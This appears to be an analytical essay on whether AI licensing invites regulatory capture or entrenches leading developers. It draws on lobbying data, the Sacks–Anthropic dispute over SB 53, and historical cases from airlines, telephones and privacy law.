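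Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry hired 85 percent of them. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to slightly more than $3 million over the same three years. These are very small sums for companies of their size. Figures in Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026) imply that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, roughly 3,000 times its lobbying spending.

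The sums in elections are much larger. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light national rules instead of state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

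Such money can influence legislators without buying anyone's vote. A legislator who sees a colleague face a multimillion-dollar campaign over one bill may decide not to write a similar one. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that many elected officials took Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement about political donations to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

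Some current proposals let AI developers choose and pay their evaluators, who may also need a developer's permission to use its model. Even an evaluator with secure funding may become too close to developers, because evaluators and company staff often attend the same events.

Officials who believe that any delay would let China win will resist most safety rules, even if no one lobbies them about a particular rule. Officials who believe that only a few laboratories are responsible enough to hold powerful models will tend to favour those laboratories. Either belief could be correct. Carpenter and Moss would count the spread of such a belief as capture only if companies had deliberately promoted it for their own benefit and the public was worse off. Many of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought there was little anyone could do specifically about influence through shared assumptions.

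Groups other than AI companies could also capture an AI regulator. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies all have reasons to hold AI back. Lawyers might, for example, persuade an agency to reject a model that gives cheap legal advice, and describe the rejection as consumer protection.

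### David Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called it "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

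Dario Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed to SB 53, the California law that Cuéllar's group had informed. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had supported that exemption and proposed an early version of it. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company would rather have one federal standard than many state laws.

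The dispute has since shifted to stronger rules. In July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable models from start-ups and universities (Quartz, 2026). Critics were then accusing Anthropic of lobbying to restrict open-weight models, and Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. In August Sacks, by then out of office, repeated the capture charge and said that an AI agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval.

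Carpenter and Moss's test is easiest to apply to SB 53, because it is already law. As a baseline, suppose a law serves the public if it reduces the risk of a catastrophe enough to outweigh the delay and lost competition it causes. Sacks would probably give more weight to competition. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he himself thinks it is too powerful to centralise.

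The accusation of regulatory capture fails because there is little sign that SB 53 moved policy away from the public interest, on either view of that interest. The law makes Anthropic publish documents and leaves nearly all start-ups alone. Anthropic did benefit, because it already published its safety rules and the law made less open competitors do the same. But those competitors were mostly other large companies, and the public gained access to their rules.

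Anthropic supported SB 53. Its intent is harder to establish, because a company that sincerely feared AI and one that wanted to burden competitors could have made the same public arguments. The claim that Anthropic's support caused the law to pass is weak, because California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Anthropic had also asked for changes that weakened the earlier bill.

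Amodei's reply is also incomplete. Most start-ups that buy Claude build applications, and Anthropic has good reason to want them to do well, but that reason doesn't extend to a start-up that trains a competing model. A revenue exemption also stops helping a competitor once its revenue passes the limit. Kahn reports Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while favouring smaller ones. Economists could test this by comparing what frontier and smaller companies spend on compliance once such rules exist.

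Mandatory testing before release is a more serious candidate for regulatory capture than SB 53, because a slow or expensive test could keep competitors' models off the market. Congress hasn't enacted such a requirement, so policy hasn't changed yet. The case for calling it capture would be much stronger if Anthropic helped write tests that its own models passed easily and that open-weight models failed for reasons unrelated to danger. Internal documents showing that Anthropic intended this result would come close to proof.

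Attempts to block regulation should face the same test. In 2025 much of the AI industry supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to one. Policy did not shift, so this was lobbying but not capture. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Anyone who thinks those laws protected the public could call this a shift toward what many companies wanted. The order is at least as good a candidate for capture as SB 53, but Trump may simply have agreed with the companies.

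### Remedies and their record

The remedy with the best evidence is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment on this at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on airborne particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

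The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking an AI model would also be harder than remeasuring a chimney, because two competent teams may get different results by asking the model different questions. An agency could still require evaluators to keep full records of their tests and have a second evaluator repeat a random sample.

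Funded consumer advocates also have a fairly good record. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in a 2014 study that commissions allowed American electric utilities lower returns in states with a consumer advocate. But an advocate for electricity customers has a clear aim, usually a lower bill. An AI advocate would represent both people who want a new medical model quickly and people who want a slower pace, so Congress would have to give the office a narrower job, such as challenging weak safety evidence.

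Cooling-off periods are a less convincing safeguard. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year or more after they leave, but they can still advise the colleagues who do the lobbying. The evidence that officials favor future employers is also mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies had, on the whole, been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill. A long ban would also discourage experts from joining an AI agency. It would be better to ban former officials from working on any matter they had handled, including behind the scenes, and to pay current officials enough to stay.

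Open dockets, in which an agency publishes every submission and a record of every meeting, make capture easier to detect but don't stop it. Researchers could count industry's early contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency from its records, but keeping those records did not make the contacts less lopsided. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency alone would be enough. Transparency is still close to essential, because without it outsiders can't assess the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test. For example, the public can't tell what AI companies asked for at the closed White House meeting on the testing framework.

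A sunset clause ends a law or agency on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and most states followed. But the reviews took a lot of work, legislatures abolished few important agencies, and several states stopped doing them. The Civil Aeronautics Board did close on schedule in 1984, after Congress decided in 1978 to open the airline market.

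A sunset clause in an AI law could make corrosive capture easier. If a safety law expired after five years, developers who disliked it would only have to block its renewal. Congress could avoid this by making the agency's core powers permanent and putting expiry dates on exemptions, so that companies would have to justify their exemptions again in public.

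## Whether licences protect the companies that already lead

An agency that no company has captured can still favour large, established companies if its licences create an entry barrier. An entry barrier is a cost or rule that only newcomers face, or that established companies can bear more easily. Licensing can create one through fixed compliance costs, delays, and rules that let existing companies object to new ones.

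### Barriers without capture

Fixed costs favour large companies. If every applicant must pay for a $2 million security audit, a company with ten times the sales spreads the cost over ten times as much revenue. It has this advantage even if the official who requires the audit doesn't care which company wins. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that new medicines worked, not only that they were safe. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) cites a 1990 study that found the requirement reduced innovation more at small firms than at large ones.

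Carpenter's own contribution is a mathematical model of an agency that approves products and has no favourites. The agency fears approving something dangerous because it would lose its reputation for protecting the public, and a later recall would not restore it. It watches test results, which mix the product's real danger with chance:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the true danger, z(t) is random variation and σ measures how noisy the tests are. The agency approves the product once its estimate of μ falls to a limit that is strictest at the start, when the agency knows least, and loosens as evidence accumulates.

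A product's danger depends partly on the company that makes it, so a company the agency already knows has an advantage. In Carpenter's model, the agency's uncertainty about a company, measured as a variance, starts at 1 and falls to 1/(1 + M) after M approved products, if no others are pending. After four approvals it is 0.2. If uncertainty about the new product itself adds another 1, the familiar company starts at 1.2 and an unknown company at 2. If the noise in test results has a variance (σ²) of 6, with time counted in months, the newcomer needs two months of testing before the agency knows as much about its product as it knew about the familiar company's on the first day. The familiar company can therefore expect faster approval, even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average.

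Companies that enter a market first also have an advantage. Patients with no treatment press the drug agency to hurry, but most stop once they have one. If the first drug for a disease cures 60 of every 100 patients, a better drug that cures 80 percent of the remaining 40 would help only 32 more, so the agency has less reason to hurry with the second drug.

Carpenter argues that delay itself harms small firms more than large ones, because a start-up may run out of cash or lose its investors, though this argument is not derived from the model. Several studies have found that the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs faster for companies that submit more applications. An agency captured by industry would produce this pattern, but the neutral agency Carpenter describes would produce it too.

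The model does not include a right to object, but even a fair hearing can also protect an established company, because the time it takes delays new competitors.

### Airlines before and after 1978

Congress began regulating airlines in 1938, partly for safety. Many airlines were near bankruptcy, and after a series of fatal crashes Congress decided that they had to be financially stable to be safe and that competition should be reduced, according to GAO's *Deregulation*. The Civil Aeronautics Board then controlled fares and routes. Over the next 40 years it received 79 applications to start new trunk airlines, which flew between major cities, and approved none. Mergers reduced the original 16 trunk airlines to 10 by 1974.

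The board also held a hearing whenever an airline proposed a substantial change in fares. Competitors could oppose the change or use the time to propose a matching fare, so an airline gained little by cutting its prices first. The board did not control airlines that flew only within a single state, and some of them charged about half as much for similar trips.

Congress began phasing out these controls in 1978. By 1984, 26 airlines had started scheduled interstate service and 19 had disappeared, which raised the total from 30 to 37. The trunk airlines' share of passenger traffic fell from 87.2 to 73.3 percent. It had been falling before 1978, but much more slowly. The average fare per mile fell by 6 percent after inflation, but 114 small communities lost scheduled service.

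GAO could not tell how much of this was due to deregulation, because two recessions, a jump in fuel prices and an air traffic controllers' strike occurred in the same years. Fares had also been falling in real terms before 1978. The longer record is still favourable. GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (2006) found that the median fare had fallen by almost 40 percent in real terms since 1980, while the average number of competitors in a market had risen from 2.2 to 3.5.

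Some barriers to new airlines remained after the board was gone. In 1999, GAO's *Airline Deregulation* found that airlines' operating and marketing practices were keeping newcomers out of several important markets.

The board's record is most relevant to a certificate rule for AI training runs. An agency that had to find a public need for each run could refuse a newcomer because existing developers already met the need. A licence based only on safety would not give the agency that reason to refuse.

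### How competitors entered the telephone market

For decades the FCC protected AT&T's telephone monopoly even against trivial competition. A small company called Hush-A-Phone sold a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that others in the room could not overhear. AT&T's terms of service barred customers from attaching it, and the FCC sided with AT&T until a court overruled the agency in 1956.

MCI applied in 1963 to build a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis. According to Hagley's *McGowan at MCI*, the incumbents AT&T and Western Union opposed the application. AT&T argued that nobody needed the service and that competition would force it to raise its rates. It charged the same for calls over similar distances, so busy routes helped to keep calls cheap in thinly populated areas. This concern was reasonable, but it was also a reason to exclude almost any competitor. The FCC's commissioners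 were split three to three until the president appointed a seventh, and the agency approved the application in 1969. MCI opened the line in January 1972, more than eight years after applying.

MCI charged less than AT&T. A daytime business call from New York to Boston was $1.28 with MCI and $1.74 with AT&T, according to Time's *MCI battles with AT&T*. But when MCI expanded into ordinary long-distance calls with a service called Execunet, the FCC ordered it to stop. In *MCI Telecommunications Corporation* (1977), Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit rejected the order because the FCC had never properly decided that an AT&T monopoly would serve the public.

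The market opened much further in 1984, when an antitrust settlement made AT&T give up its local telephone companies. These companies had to connect competing long-distance carriers on equal terms. Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner (1998), in *Long Distance Market Shares, First Quarter 1998*, reported that AT&T's share of interstate calling minutes fell from 84.2 percent in the third quarter of 1984 to 50.9 percent at the end of 1997. AT&T's own traffic had doubled, but its competitors' had grown more than tenfold. The FCC (2003) reported that AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to less than 38 percent by 2001. By then, more than 1,000 small carriers shared almost 24 percent of that revenue.

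Cheaper technology also helped these competitors, but few of them could have reached customers without equal connection.

### A privacy law and market share

A more recent example is the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. In a 2023 article, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent.

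Website owners could be liable for what their suppliers did with visitors' data, which gave them a reason to keep the suppliers they trusted most. The effect faded across the market as a whole by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising. A compliance rule can therefore help large companies quickly without permanently changing the whole market.

A rule is more likely to have a lasting effect when it makes starting a business expensive. Stephen Ryan estimated in 2012 that the American clean air rules of 1990 had greatly raised the cost of opening a cement plant. Existing producers also had to comply, but they may have gained overall because fewer competitors entered.

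### The same rule for two AI developers

Suppose Congress requires every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on outside tests, security and reports, and to wait 45 days for approval of each new model. Of two invented developers, Elm has $50 million in annual revenue and Oak has $10 billion. Each releases one model a year, and that model would raise the developer's sales by 40 percent.

| | Elm | Oak |
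|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Fixed compliance cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Fixed cost as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.05% |
| Sales lost during the 45 days | $2.5 million | $493 million |
| Lost sales as a share of revenue | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The fixed cost is 200 times heavier for Elm, but both companies lose the same share of their sales to the delay. For Elm, the main problem with the delay is running short of cash. If it spends $120 million a year and has $30 million in the bank, its money will last about five months, and the wait uses up six weeks of that. Oak can keep selling its older models and borrow easily.

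A right to object would make Elm's position worse. If a contested application cost each side $1 million in legal and expert fees, Elm would spend 2 percent of its revenue and Oak 0.01 percent. Oak might also learn enough from the hearing to prepare a competing product, much as airlines used fare hearings to match each other's prices. Elm could rarely afford to object to Oak's models in return.

Now suppose Congress exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Elm escapes all these costs. A third company, Rowan, has just under $500 million in revenue and keeps 25 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. If Rowan reaches $500 million, it must pay the $5 million and will lose about $6 million in profit to the delay. It needs roughly $45 million in extra sales to recover that, so it would make more profit with $499 million in revenue than with $540 million.

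Rowan might stay small or sell itself to Oak, which already pays the fixed cost. Companies do respond to such thresholds. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many firms stayed just below that size.

The problem is smaller for AI companies because they often grow much faster than French manufacturers. If Rowan's revenue doubled every year, it would grow from $500 million to $545 million in about six weeks. The threshold would mostly discourage slower-growing companies, such as one that makes models only for hospitals. Congress could help them by phasing in the duties over two years or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

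### Wheeler's case against AI licences

Tom Wheeler argues from experience that licences would entrench the leading AI companies. As chairman of the FCC from 2013 to 2017, he was responsible for more than three million spectrum licences. In his Brookings essay, he recalls that the government originally expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices, competition and fairness in return for their licences. Broadcasters gradually got these expectations weakened or removed but kept their valuable rights to the airwaves. Wheeler calls a licence a vehicle for "incumbent enrichment" and thinks legislators like licensing because it is simple.

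Safety licences for AI should protect established companies much less than broadcasting or airline regulation did. A broadcaster's licence is valuable largely because nobody else may use the same frequency, and the Civil Aeronautics Board restricted the number of airlines. An AI agency, by contrast, could license every developer that passed its tests. Safety licences would probably still protect established companies to some extent, since regulators don't limit the number of drug companies either, and large ones still get faster approvals.

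Wheeler would prefer a new agency that enforced standards on all AI developers instead of licensing a few. He compares this to the FCC's rules on radio interference, which applied even to the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo and controlled the toy's effects, not its design. Standards without advance approval would avoid most of the delay and the objections. But if they applied to everyone, Elm would again have to pay fixed costs that it would avoid under a threshold.

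Some libertarian criticism is about slowing American developers rather than entrenching the leading ones. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* objects that Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would consume time and resources that developers could use to maintain America's lead, which could be true even if the bill slowed every company equally. David Sacks's prediction of long queues at an AI agency is closer to an argument about entrenchment, because delays hurt a company with one product more than a company with ten.

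### Open-weight developers

Licensing could burden open-weight developers more than their closed competitors. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests and block them. A company that publishes the weights usually can't monitor users. It also can't guarantee that its safeguards will stay in place, because users can often remove them with little computing power, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. If a licence required monitoring or safeguards that users can't remove, a closed developer would have an extra expense, while an open one would have to stop publishing its weights.

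An open-weight developer might also wait longer for approval. In Carpenter's model, an agency delays because it can't undo the damage to its reputation from a bad approval. An AI agency may approve a hosted model on less evidence if it can quickly withdraw the model, but it can't withdraw published weights. However, outsiders can study an open developer's earlier models without its permission. If the agency used their findings, it could get to know a new open-weight company faster than a new closed one.

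Wheeler describes open models as cheaper and "good enough" for many uses, so a start-up may build its product on one instead of paying Anthropic or OpenAI. If the agency refused to license open models, some of those start-ups would have to buy from the closed developers, which would gain even if they had never lobbied for the rule.

Open weights can still be dangerous, but an agency should compare a new open model with those that people can already download. Refusing a model that adds almost no danger would protect only closed developers. If the model would give attackers a substantially new ability, refusing it may be justified even though it reduces competition.

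Wheeler also doubts that licensing could work when open models are widely available. At the FCC he helped shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy to set up. This is a strong objection to licensing the use of existing models, but a much weaker one to licensing the training of new frontier models, which requires far more computing power than a laptop has.

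### What supporters of licensing can answer

Supporters of licensing can point out that California's SB 53 (2025) and most of the federal proposals use thresholds to spare small developers the heaviest duties. But a fixed compute threshold will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. At $2 an hour per chip, using the chips in the earlier Cedar example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, the same run would cost about $23 million five years later. Congress would need to review the threshold regularly to check whom it burdens and which dangerous models it misses.

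Another reply is that the cost of training already keeps most companies out. Spending $5 million on compliance adds less than 4 percent to the cost of a $140 million training run. This argument is convincing for a company that wants to match the largest developers by using as much computing power.

Compliance costs would weigh more heavily on companies that find cheaper ways to train models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that competed with some of the best American ones. DeepSeek said the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A $5 million compliance bill would have nearly doubled that figure. But the run used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a licensing threshold of 10²⁶ would have exempted it.

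Some duties can also help newcomers, as the duty to connect rivals on equal terms did in the telephone market. A ban on cutting off competitors unfairly would mostly help companies that build applications, such as Windsurf. Elm, which trains its own models, would benefit more from equal access to cloud computing.

Some evidence from the informal American system in 2026 so far doesn't fit the entrenchment argument well. The government delayed two of the leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and exempted open-weight models from testing for now, so competitors had a chance to win customers. But both companies had the staff to help officials with their tests and the money to wait for the result, and a start-up might have had neither. Two cases are too few to show whether the system has changed anyone's market share.

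Congress could design a licence to reduce all three barriers. The agency could test small developers' models at public expense and recover the money through fees on the largest companies. It could have a short deadline for deciding on models that developers can withdraw. Competitors could submit evidence of danger, but the agency would have to ignore any argument that the public already has enough models or that an existing company would lose money.
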